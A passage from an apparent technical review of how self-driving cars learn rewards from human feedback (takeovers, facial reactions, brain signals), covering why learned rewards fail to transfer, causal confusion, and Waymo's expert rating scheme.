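where a_h is the person's action, a_n is the agent's, π is the probability that the policy gives to each, β is 0.1 and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with β log π in place of the return, which is why no separate reward is needed. If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.2 and its own 0.8, the loss is 0.76. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.63. A second term in the training makes the agent copy what the person did during the takeover.

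The number of predicted states is a compromise. With too few, the agent learns little about the danger ahead. With too many, the labels become wrong, because a person who steers left to avoid a parked car will want to straighten up soon afterwards. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent's average return J falls short of the person's:

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\left(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{pref}} + \delta_{dist}\right)$$

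ε is the error left over from training, δ_pref measures how wrong the labels are, and δ_dist measures how much the labelled states differ from those the agent actually visits. Predicting further ahead increases δ_pref but reduces δ_dist. In the driving tests, four predicted states worked best.

Five students with driving licences and gaming experience trained cars this way in the MetaDrive simulator. After 10,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes, the cars reached their destination in 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for the best earlier method after the same number of steps and 95% for human drivers. The students were in control for 29% of the training.

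Cai and colleagues used a neural network instead of a person in most of their other experiments. It took over whenever the predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow on average. Its takeovers therefore always had one of these three causes, unlike those of the commuters. In these experiments, removing the preferences over predicted states cut the success rate from 81% to 42%. A crude prediction that treated all other traffic as stationary gave a success rate of 78%, almost as high as with the simulator's own prediction.

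Most of the earlier methods did worse with real people than with the network, and one fell from 36% to 11%. The new method lost only about five points, which suggests that it copes better with human inconsistency, though five students is a small sample. However, Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best correction. They told the students to take over when the path looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted. But the test runs measured arrival, so they can't show whether a car learned anyone's personal style.

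### Learning from real drivers' mistakes

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in cars on the streets of Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. About a third involved navigation, another third lane changes, and a fifth obstacles.

Ren and colleagues treat the recorded drive as suspect because the driver may have taken over too late or for no good reason. If the takeover was late, the same correction would have been better a second or two earlier. If it was unnecessary, the car's original plan was probably better. The program therefore moves the driver's correction forward in time by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, and also takes the car's own 32 plans with three random variations of each. Together with the recorded drive, this gives 134 possible paths for the next six seconds. But in two of the four examples they illustrate,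 correcting earlier takes the car off the drivable area.

A neural network, the scorer, then learns to score each path. In ordinary driving, it learns to give the highest score to the path closest to what really happened. In the six seconds before a takeover, that objective has only a tenth of its usual weight, and the scorer also learns to score the recorded path below the general level of the alternatives. Nobody has to decide whether a particular takeover was late or unnecessary.

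Ren and colleagues use the scorer, a reward model, to choose examples for the car to imitate rather than as a reward. If a path scores more than 0.1 higher than the recorded one in the six seconds before a takeover, it becomes the new example. This happened in about 34% of cases.

In tests, the updated car drove through scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings. The simulator redrew the camera images as the car moved, but the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements and could not react to the car. A run succeeded if it passed automatic checks, mainly for collisions.

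| How the car was updated | Success rate | Successful runs out of 587 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 70.87% | 416 |
| Imitating the recorded drives | 75.30% | 442 |
| Training directly on the scorer's output | 77.34% | 454 |
| Imitating the paths the scorer chose | 81.60% | 479 |

The method in the third row is closest to the usual use of a learned reward, and it gained less than imitating the chosen paths. Ren and colleagues suggest that as the car changes, it produces paths unlike those the scorer trained on, so the scores become less reliable.

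The advantage over plain imitation depends on how far the program moves corrections forward. When the limit was 1.5 seconds instead of 2.5, the success rate was 75.9%, about the same as for plain imitation, although the set of valid scenes differed slightly. Ren and colleagues give one figure per method, so it is hard to tell how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

They also tested the scorer by itself, on human driving without takeovers. Over six seconds, the path it chose was on average 1.56 metres from the driver's actual path, compared with 5.00 metres for a random choice and 0.33 for the closest path available. So the scorer identifies normal driving fairly well, but this test doesn't show whether it can distinguish necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones. To find out, researchers could ask drivers why they took over, as the commuter study did, and compare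 their answers with the scores.

### From faces to rewards

A startled face is harder to interpret than a takeover because it doesn't show which way the person wanted to go, or even what startled them. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first train a program to interpret people's reactions in a task whose reward is known. The program then uses people's reactions to infer a reward that the agent isn't given.

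For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, each watched three rounds of a simple game called Robotaxi. A bus moves around an 8-by-8 grid, gaining 6 points for picking up a passenger and losing 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Each point was worth a dollar to the person watching. This gave participants a reason to want the bus to score well, so Cui and colleagues could label each reaction with a known reward value. The researchers told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, and did not ask them to teach the bus.

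Software extracted facial muscle movements and head motion from the videos. A neural network then learned to use these movements to predict which of the three rewards had just occurred. Its input did not include the game, so in principle it could also be used on reactions to something else.

Facial expressions in the recordings could easily mislead. Reactions tended to start anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it, because people could often see what was coming. If the bus picks up a passenger and hits a roadblock two seconds later, a frown in between could be about either. Smiles were common but had no strong link to good or bad events. Frowns and nods were more informative, but even they did little to distinguish a loss of 1 from a loss of 5. This is a serious problem for a driving agent, because its reward has to penalise injuring a pedestrian far more than scraping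 a kerb.

Six of the researchers tried the task themselves, watching the faces next to a disguised version of the game and ranking the three objects by value. Their average Kendall's τ was 0.21, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is the average from guessing and −1 is the reverse order. A score of 0.21 means ordering about 60% of the pairs correctly. The best of the six scored 0.57, or 78% of pairs.

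The program combines evidence from a whole round. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three objects, and each starts with a probability of 1/6. Cui and colleagues update these with

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

where m is one of the six assignments, q is the reward event and x is the person's reaction. Suppose the bus hits a roadblock, and from the person's face the network gives a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.2 to −5. The two assignments in which roadblocks are worth 6 rise to 0.25 each, the two with −1 fall to 0.15 and the two with −5 fall to 0.10. This reaction has pushed the program towards the wrong answer, and it will need others to recover.

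The program ranked the objects significantly better than guessing on rounds that Cui and colleagues had kept out of the training (p = 0.0024). It also did so when trained without hand-labelled gestures, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207). The held-out rounds came from the same 17 people as the training rounds.

### The live test and the robot arm

In the second stage, the bus started with no information about the rewards. As it drove, the program used a new person's facial expressions to update the probability of each of the six possible reward assignments, and the bus followed a policy suited to the most likely one. So the method learns a reward, although it only has to pick one of six.

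The ten people in this test were unpaid friends of the researchers, who ran it in their own homes during the Covid-19 pandemic, and none had practised the game. The three rewards add up to zero, so a bus that hits each kind of object equally often scores about zero. Nine of the ten rounds ended with a positive score, and eight were significantly better than random driving. In seven rounds, the program ended up favouring a reward that leads to the best behaviour. These rewards appear to be the two assignments that rank passengers highest. If so, a random guess would pick one of them a third of the time, and guessing would succeed in seven or more of ten rounds about 2% of the time. This is encouraging for such an informal test, and a paid repeat with more people would be easy to run.

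Cui and colleagues also tried the reaction mapping on a robot arm that sorts drinks cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of eight prepared movements, and money again depended on the result. People seemed to react to a whole movement rather than single steps, so the program averaged how positive each person's face looked throughout. It then averaged these scores across people to rank the eight movements. The ranking agreed well with the true rewards (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

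The program's procedure for interpreting faces transferred from the taxi to the arm. The taxi's reward would be useless to the arm, which has no passengers to pick up. The test covered only eight short movements and people whose faces were already in the training data, so it doesn't show that the procedure works for a new person on a new task.

Facial expressions would be harder to interpret in a real car. The participants had money at stake and nothing else to look at, while a passenger may be frowning at a phone. Someone who knows that the car adapts to facial expressions could also fake them, a risk that Cui and colleagues raise.

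They also tried to use faces to predict the advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues think human feedback tracks, but the network only memorised its training data. So it is unclear whether a smile marks a good outcome or merely one that was better than expected.

### Predicted brain responses as a penalty

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) uses electrical activity in the brain. Electrodes on the scalp typically pick up a peak called the P3 about 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected happens, and this peak also tends to grow with mental effort. The researchers recorded it while people drove in the CARLA simulator in virtual reality. They analysed data from 20 of the 32 people they recruited, excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement.

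In one scenario, the participant followed a car that braked suddenly every few seconds. In the other, they turned left across traffic that did not give way. In the braking scenario, the response was much stronger when participants had to brake themselves than when a computer braked for them.

An agent in training has no brain to record, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict from images of the road whether a driver would show a strong response. It was right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The agent's reward at each step is

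$$r = \beta\, r_{cog} + r_{collide} + \omega\, r_{idle} + \delta\, r_{gap}$$

The first term, r_cog, is the predicted probability of a strong brain response. With β = −1, the agent loses up to one point per step in situations that a driver would probably find demanding. A collision subtracts 100 points, standing almost still has a base penalty of 1, and the last term rewards a good following distance. The researchers chose all the weights. Human feedback supplies only the learned term r_cog, and the agent trains on the whole sum by ordinary reinforcement learning.

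Five cars were trained with each method and tested in a different simulated town. The table gives each method's CARLA driving score out of 100 and the spread between its five cars.

| Method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitating human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Human guidance during training | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety constraint | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
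| Reward learned from preference comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The cars trained with predicted brain responses had the best average in both scenarios. They also had the best infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each collision. For emergency braking it was 0.84, against 0.66 for standard reinforcement learning. If the spreads are standard deviations, their 63-point lead over standard reinforcement learning in the braking scenario is nearly four times its standard error, so it is probably real. Their lead over preference comparisons is 13 points in one scenario and 8 in the other, only about 0.6 standard errors in each case, and five cars per method are too few to show that brain signals work better.

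They also did not clearly save time. Three people made the 2,000 comparisons in about 10 hours. The braking recordings alone took four sessions of about six minutes for each of the 20 people, or eight hours in total, not counting the time to fit 64 electrodes.

These signals are also doubtful as feedback on the agent, because the participants were driving themselves and never saw the agent drive. Their brains were responding to the road. A strong response means that a situation was surprising or demanding, which can happen even when the driver is doing everything right. Someone who feels comfortable following too closely may show no response. The predictor may have learned only to recognise a car looming ahead. If so, a reward term that penalised closing in too fast might help just as much, without brain recordings. The researchers could test this by training another set of cars with such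 a term.

The paper calls its current predictor "scenario-specific". The cars drove in new towns but met the same kind of event there as in training. The predictor has no recorded responses to a child running into the road or a cyclist swerving, but its output would still go into the reward at every step.

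## Why can a reward learned in one setting fail in another?

Several rewards may fit the same feedback but disagree in situations the feedback never covered. A reward model may also have learned to score something that merely accompanied good driving. Either problem can go unnoticed until the reward is used in a new setting.

A difference in one weight can change how a car drives on a bend but not on a straight road, as an invented example shows. A car loses points for straying from its position in the lane and for turning. As in the Warwick reward, the penalty for a turn is its angle divided by 2π, but here it is multiplied by a steering weight. On a straight road, cars trained with weights of 1 and 1.5 drive the same way, because going straight loses no points under either. On a bend, keeping to the lane takes eight more turns of π/8 than cutting the corner. The penalty for these turns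 is 8 × 1/16 = 0.5 times the weight, which is 0.5 for the first car and 0.75 for the second. Cutting the corner loses 0.6 points for position, so the first car keeps to the lane and the second cuts the corner.

| Steering weight | Cost of keeping the lane | Cost of cutting the corner | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Keeps the lane |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | Cuts the corner |

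The behaviour on a bend changes at a weight of 1.2. People who watched both cars on the straight road would have no reason to rate them differently, however many drives they saw. If training happened to settle on 1.5, nobody would see the effect until the car reached a bend.

The designer could have found out whether the person's weight was 1 or 1.5 by asking them to compare two staged drives on the straight road. In one, the car could make eight small corrections to hold its position, and in the other it could drift smoothly off line, for a penalty of 0.6. Someone whose weight is 1 would prefer the corrections, and someone whose weight is 1.5 would prefer the drift. But neither trained car would drive like this on a straight road, so feedback on the cars' own driving would not include the comparison.

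### When shaping stops being harmless

Some differences between rewards never matter in the setting where people gave the feedback. The best-known case is *potential-based shaping*, the safe form of reward shaping in which the added term is the change in some score of the state. If Φ(s) is that score, called the potential, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

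*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits this form to Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best. Over a whole drive, the potential of each state between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential at the end is 0, the drive's return changes by −Φ of the starting state. This change is the same for every drive from the same start, so their order stays the same.

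Shaping works under any dynamics, provided the program calculates the shaping term from the state the car actually reaches. Many rewards use only the current state and the action. In a deterministic simulator, these two determine the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that such a reward can therefore still absorb any shaping term, but it then has the simulator's dynamics built into it.

In another invented example without discounting, a car is approaching a crossing. It loses 1 point for the delay if it brakes early and nothing if it brakes late, but it loses 10 points in the next step if it ends up on the crossing. On a dry road, it stops in time either way. Suppose the learned reward also includes a potential of 20 for standing safely in front of the crossing. On the dry road, the car then gains an extra 20 points by braking and loses them again when it moves on.

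| | Brake early | Brake late |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, dry road | −1 | 0 |
| Learned reward, dry road | 19 − 20 = −1 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| True reward, icy road | −1 | −10 |
| Learned reward, icy road | 19 − 20 = −1 | 20 − 10 = 10 |

On ice, a car that brakes late slides onto the crossing. It keeps the 20 points it earned for braking because it never reaches the safe state, where it would lose them. A new driver trained on this reward in icy conditions would therefore learn to brake late, even though the reward matched the true reward on every dry-road drive.

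Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2017 to address this problem. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator was trying to maximise it. One remedy is to make the reward depend only on the state. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) lists this among the known ways to remove the ambiguity. In the crossing example, a state-only reward could not give 20 points for braking. The restriction is awkward for driving because passengers care about actions such as hard braking, so a designer would have to include the car's acceleration and steering in the state.

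### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited feedback of different kinds can reveal about a reward. They assume a finite number of states and people who respond exactly as a mathematical model predicts. The model for the noisy comparisons below is Bradley–Terry.

| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who usually picks the better action | Potential-based shaping, how the reward is divided among an action's possible results, and anything the car can't reach |
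| Noisy comparisons of complete drives | Shaping that has the same potential at every starting point, and anything the car can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of driving | Only the reward for events that are impossible in the simulator |
| Error-free comparisons of any two pieces of driving | At least the overall scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are 0 |

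In the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse of two drives less often as the gap in reward between them grows, so their error rate shows how large the gap is. If people never erred, their choices would show only which drive is better.

How much worse one outcome is than another matters whenever the car has to take risks. With a collision penalty of either 10 or 90,000, a crash can score lower than staying parked, and staying parked lower than finishing the trip, so even error-free comparisons of these three outcomes would not show which penalty is right. But a car trained with the penalty of 10 would accept a far higher risk of crashing, as Knox and colleagues' audit showed. According to Skalse and colleagues, most other kinds of feedback are good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment, because the ambiguity they leave in the reward doesn't affect which policy is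 best.

Moving to new dynamics is another matter. Suppose that on a wet road, braking stops the car 90% of the time and makes it skid 10% of the time. The true reward is 0 for stopping and −10 for skidding, an average of −1. A reward of −2 for stopping and 8 for skidding has the same average:

$$0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 8 = -1$$

Demonstrations on this road can't distinguish the two rewards, because a demonstrator who chooses by average reward would act the same way under either. On a slipperier road, where half of all attempts end in a skid, the true reward averages −5 and the false one +3. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's results have different chances in two environments, then for any average you choose, some reward fits the original environment perfectly and gives the action that average in the new one. Their proof amounts to solving two equations, one for each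 road, with the rewards for the different results as the unknowns.

This result applies to rewards that can depend on the next state, and to feedback that reflects only averages. Someone who compares a clip of a skid with a clip of a safe stop would rule out a reward of 8 for skidding. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to demonstrations, as long as the clips include skids. Cars stop instantly in the Warwick simulator, so no amount of feedback collected there would cover a car that brakes and keeps sliding.

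The most informative comparisons in the table are also hard to collect. The proof that they reveal the whole reward relies on comparing a single step of driving with no driving at all, which is a strange comparison to ask a pedestrian to make. Researchers more often show clips of equal length, so adding 3 points to every step raises both returns equally and doesn't change any answer. The Warwick reward subtracts 3 points from every step, and without this penalty a slow car could earn more by staying on the road longer. Equal-length clips can't show whether people have this penalty in mind, and the difference matters when drives can end at different times.

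### When a learned reward does transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a developer could use a reward learned from one car in one city to train another car in another city. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if the best policy for the learned reward has a regret of at most ε in each environment. Regret is the true return lost by following that policy instead of the best one. Their analysis assumes that the experts giving demonstrations share the same true reward, that they sometimes choose worse actions in a way the learner can model, and that every state occurs with at least some minimum frequency.

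Under these conditions, knowing an expert's policy perfectly in one environment determines the reward except for shaping terms. With state-action rewards, the dynamics determine which shaping terms are harmless. The 20 points for braking can't be detected from an expert's driving on dry roads, but an expert's early braking on ice would reveal them. Demonstrations in two environments therefore rule out every shaping term that isn't harmless in both. If the only terms left add the same constant to every step, the reward transfers to any other dynamics. These constants are harmless because runs in this theory never end.

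But nobody knows an expert's policy perfectly, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with a small example that the guarantee can fail without that knowledge. The example has a good state, worth 1 point per step, and a bad state, worth 0. In one training environment, the next state is bad 75% of the time whatever the expert does. In the other, it is bad 25% of the time, and one action in the bad state raises that chance very slightly. Because the expert's actions have almost no effect on the next state, they reveal very little about what the expert wants, and a learner could conclude that the expert wants the exact opposite. That reversed reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, even though the two environments pass the formal test.

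In a third environment, the agent can stay in the good state or leave it. An agent trained on the reversed reward leaves at every opportunity. With the example's discount of 0.9, and ignoring the experts' occasional random actions, it would collect 5 points on average instead of 9.5. So a reward can fit its training data closely and still produce a policy with high regret. Fluri and colleagues also study such cases.

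Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle, θ, which measures how different the harmless shaping terms of the two environments are. They prove that the learned reward is ε-transferable to any dynamics with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

Here ε̂ is the larger of the two experts' shortfalls from optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. As the angle θ shrinks from 90 to 10 degrees, sin²(θ/2) falls from 0.5 to 0.0076, so the same fit to the demonstrations allows about 66 times as much regret elsewhere.

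The formula shows why varied environments help, but its constants are too large to give a car developer a usable guarantee. For the usual model of random actions, they include the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With the Warwick car's 25 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 25¹⁰², a number with 143 digits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that they describe the worst case.

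They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers approximately to environments with similar enough dynamics, which could cover a slightly heavier car or slightly worse brakes. They tested the effect of variety in a grid world where wind pushes the agent off course. They learned rewards from two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, then trained agents on these rewards in a south wind and in a world with swapped controls. The stronger the winds during the demonstrations, the larger the angle and the better the rewards transferred.

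All of these guarantees require the true reward to be the same in every setting. This assumption is reasonable when one person drives on dry and icy roads, but less reasonable for pedestrians in two cities. If people in one city want a steering weight below 1.2 and people in the other want one above it, they have no shared reward for their combined feedback to uncover.

### Rewards that depend on the wrong thing

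In the cases so far, the learner used its feedback correctly, but the feedback was not enough. A reward model can also fit its feedback with a poor explanation when better ones are available. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this systematically for rewards learned from comparisons. *Causal confusion* means that a model relies on something that was correlated with the cause in its training data instead of on the cause itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion* when it happens in reward learning.

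Suppose that people compare clips of cars at a crossing and prefer the cars that give way to pedestrians. In these clips, the cars that give way also happen to drive slowly throughout. A reward model could predict every choice by giving slower cars higher scores and ignoring the pedestrians. On a motorway, a car trained on this reward would crawl along an empty lane.

Tien and colleagues found that such mistakes get worse when the model has irrelevant features it could use, like overall speed in this example, when people's answers are noisy, or when information is missing. Noise makes it harder to tell a real pattern from an accidental one. If the model receives the car's speed but not the pedestrian's position, it can't learn the right explanation even from perfect answers.

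They also found that training an agent on a mistaken reward tends to push it away from the kind of behaviour the reward model was trained on. The agent then scores well on the learned reward but badly on the true one. A low average error can therefore be misleading. For example, a reward model might score 999 out of 1,000 drives correctly and give the remaining one 50 points when it deserves −50. Its average error is only 0.1 points per drive. But if no other drive earns as much as 50, an agent that succeeds in maximising the learned reward will repeat that drive every time.

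A policy can go wrong in a similar way even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* describes CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. If the reward is correct, a developer could keep it and retrain the agent on levels with the coin in different places. If the reward model has learned to reward running right instead of getting the coin, more training on it will only make the agent better at running right.

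Collecting feedback in rounds, as Christiano and colleagues did, should catch some of these errors, but only those that show up in the training environment. If every road in the simulator is a slow street with a crossing, a reward that favours low speed may never cause behaviour that anyone dislikes.

### Collecting feedback in several chosen environments

If different roads rule out different false rewards, a designer should collect feedback on more than one. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, developed a way to choose the environments and the feedback together. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a person prefers one drive to another, the weights w must satisfy

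$$w \cdot (\Phi_{better} - \Phi_{worse}) \ge 0$$

where Φ now stands for a drive's total of each feature, not for a potential. Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops all produce constraints of this form. In the bend example, someone who prefers keeping the lane shows that 0.5w ≤ 0.6, so the steering weight is at most 1.2. On a gentler bend, where cutting the corner costs only 0.4, the same person might prefer to cut it, which puts the weight at 0.8 or more. The two bends narrow the weight to between 0.8 and 1.2. A preference for driving straight over swerving on a straight road shows only that the weight is not negative.

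Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward's weights ambiguous if a second environment allows kinds of trade-off that the first doesn't. Some environments are therefore better for teaching than others. In one of their examples, a reward taught in one grid layout also works in another, but one taught in the second can fail in the first.

Their method, HSCOT, lists all the constraints that any feedback in the training environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining constraints until the whole list is covered, then chooses individual pieces of feedback in the same way. They tested it in two kinds of grid world, including one where the agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. In each of ten repetitions, they generated 50 layouts with the same true reward and kept 10 of them out of the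 teaching.

HSCOT used an average of 4 to 12 layouts, depending on the task and the type of feedback. Agents trained on these rewards had no regret in the unseen layouts of the simpler grid world and almost none in those with lava. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random left more regret in both kinds of layout. Emergency stops were the weakest type of feedback. In one illustrated set of lava layouts, they left an average regret of 0.188 even with HSCOT, while the other three types left none.

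The tests also compared the types of feedback in a single layout. With up to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one shows that, at every step, the chosen action was better than every alternative. Comparisons caught up as their number grew, and with unlimited feedback they would narrow down the weights further than any other type. An emergency stop shows only that stopping was better than carrying on. The kind of takeover Cai and colleagues used should be more informative, because it also includes a correction.

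A program, not a person, generated all of this feedback from the true reward, without mistakes. HSCOT also needed the true reward to decide what to ask, but a designer who knew the true reward would have no need to learn it. The experiment shows that a small, well-chosen set of environments can be enough, but it doesn't show how to find that set for a real person whose preferences are unknown.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by estimating the reward as they collect demonstrations. The expert first gives a demonstration in each available environment. The program then calculates where another demonstration would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward, the expert gives one there, and the program updates its estimate. An environment is informative if a small change in the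 reward would noticeably change how the expert acts, so a straight road is a poor place to learn the steering weight.

In one test, each method learned a reward from 100 demonstrations in a set of 10 small random environments. Agents then trained on that reward in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the regret in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100. In an "evenly varied" set, the training environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while an "unevenly varied" set mixed similar and very different ones.

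| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, environments chosen from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learned reward, environments taken in turn, then chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Learned reward, environments always taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments were evenly varied, using several of them mattered far more than choosing which ones to use. Choosing helped when some environments were redundant. It worked best without the initial round of going through the environments in turn, although the theory behind the method depends on that round.

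The last two rows are evidence against a common argument for learning rewards, that a reward should transfer better than a policy. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, agents trained on the learned reward did worse in new environments than a policy that copied the expert. The learned reward did better only with feedback from several environments.

In another test, the program chose among 100 mazes and often picked ones in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that no part of it is worth more than another. The driving equivalent might be a scene the car can't get through whatever it does. A designer would probably leave such a scene out of a study as useless.

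Villin and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations reduce only part of their method's regret in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. For example, a developer could collect unlimited feedback on many kinds of dry road without learning what the reward should be on ice. Their experts were simulated too, and the environments had at most 49 states, far fewer than even the Warwick simulator. But their basic idea suits driving research well, because changing the friction or road shape in a simulator costs much less than recruiting another participant.

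### Matching new situations to old ones

Even a large set of training environments will leave out some of the objects a car meets. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) leave the learned reward unchanged and translate the new situation into one it already covers. They worked with robot arms on a tabletop. In one of their examples, a robot learns from demonstrations to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The reward may amount to "avoid laptops", when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage.

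GIFT uses the language model GPT-4o in two stages:

1. The model receives the person's demonstrations and some ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path to the goal. It writes a sentence describing the intent that explains the difference.
2. In a new scene, it judges whether each object matters for that intent. If so, the program treats the object as the matching one from training. If not, the program treats it as a distraction.

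The program then calculates the old reward as if the familiar objects were there. If the intent is "pack art supplies" and the training demonstrations used a paintbrush, the program scores packing modelling clay as it would score packing a paintbrush.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects that had not appeared in training. The reward had to predict which of two movements a person with the given intent would prefer. They compared GIFT with three other methods, which matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the language model for matches without giving it an intent. GIFT predicted the preference correctly most often in every task. It beat the next best method by about 20% in two harder tasks, packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% in two simpler ones. Matching by appearance or description confused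 a paintbrush with a broomstick or a toothbrush. Without an intent, the language model often missed objects that mattered.

The simulated preferences came from a known reward, but Amin and colleagues also used demonstrations on a real robot arm. With intents inferred from these demonstrations, GIFT gave the highest scores to packing the clay and to storing a phone among other valuables. Both the simulated and the real tests used the translated reward to rank existing movements, not to train a new policy, so they don't show whether an agent would find and exploit a bad match, as Tien and colleagues' results suggest it might.

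Amin and colleagues give a mathematical bound on the error that matching can introduce. It assumes that two situations have similar rewards whenever the language model classifies them as similar. The model outputs only yes or no, so in practice the bound assumes that its matches are right. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that the program cannot abstain when a match is uncertain.

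Nobody has tested GIFT on driving, but it could help a reward learned from encounters with pedestrians treat someone in a wheelchair as a pedestrian instead of as an unknown object. An electric scooter is harder because GIFT replaces only the type of object, not its position or movement. The reward would have to score a "pedestrian" moving at 20 km/h, which may not appear in its training data. GIFT also has nothing to translate in the examples of the bend and the icy crossing, because every object in them is familiar. A sentence such as "drive smoothly and stay in the lane" fits a steering weight of 1 as well as it fits 1.5.

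## Have rewards learned from human judgement worked beyond their original setting?

Rewards learned from human judgement have so far worked only to a small extent beyond their original setting. A car that trained partly on experts' ratings of 479 traffic scenes planned slightly better in scenes it had not trained on. Another team moved a learned reward from recorded driving to a simulator, where it improved a new car's driving, but the reward's labels came from rules and a language model. None of this work used pedestrians' ratings in the reward of a car on a real street.

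How much these results mean depends on whether the test was open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop evaluation, a program compares a planned path with a recording, and the car never drives it. In closed-loop evaluation, the car drives the path it planned, then plans again from its new position. If a car drifts 20 centimetres sideways every second, the fault will barely affect its score in an open-loop test that returns it to the recorded path before each plan, but in a closed-loop test the car will be 3 metres off line after 15 seconds.

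### How Waymo's experts rate a planned path

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has published human ratings that other developers can train on. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, collected 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as a cyclist losing control or furniture lying in the road. They estimate that such situations make up less than 0.03% of driving. The rating works as follows:

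1. A trained rater watches the recording and marks the moment when the hazard becomes visible and the car has to make a decision.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds. A program sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually passes on fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three paths, at least one of which has to be a good response.
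4. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

The raters' scores are more like a driving examiner's marks than a pedestrian's feeling of safety. The basic deductions take off 2 points for a near miss, the same as for braking needlessly and making slow progress. The raters also see a map and every road user's recorded movements, which nobody at the roadside would see.

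The Rater Feedback Score extends these ratings to new plans. It compares a plan's position after 3 seconds and after 5 seconds with each of the three rated paths, and gives the plan

$$s = s_{rater} \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{lng}}{\tau_{lng}},\, \frac{\Delta_{lat}}{\tau_{lat}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right)}$$

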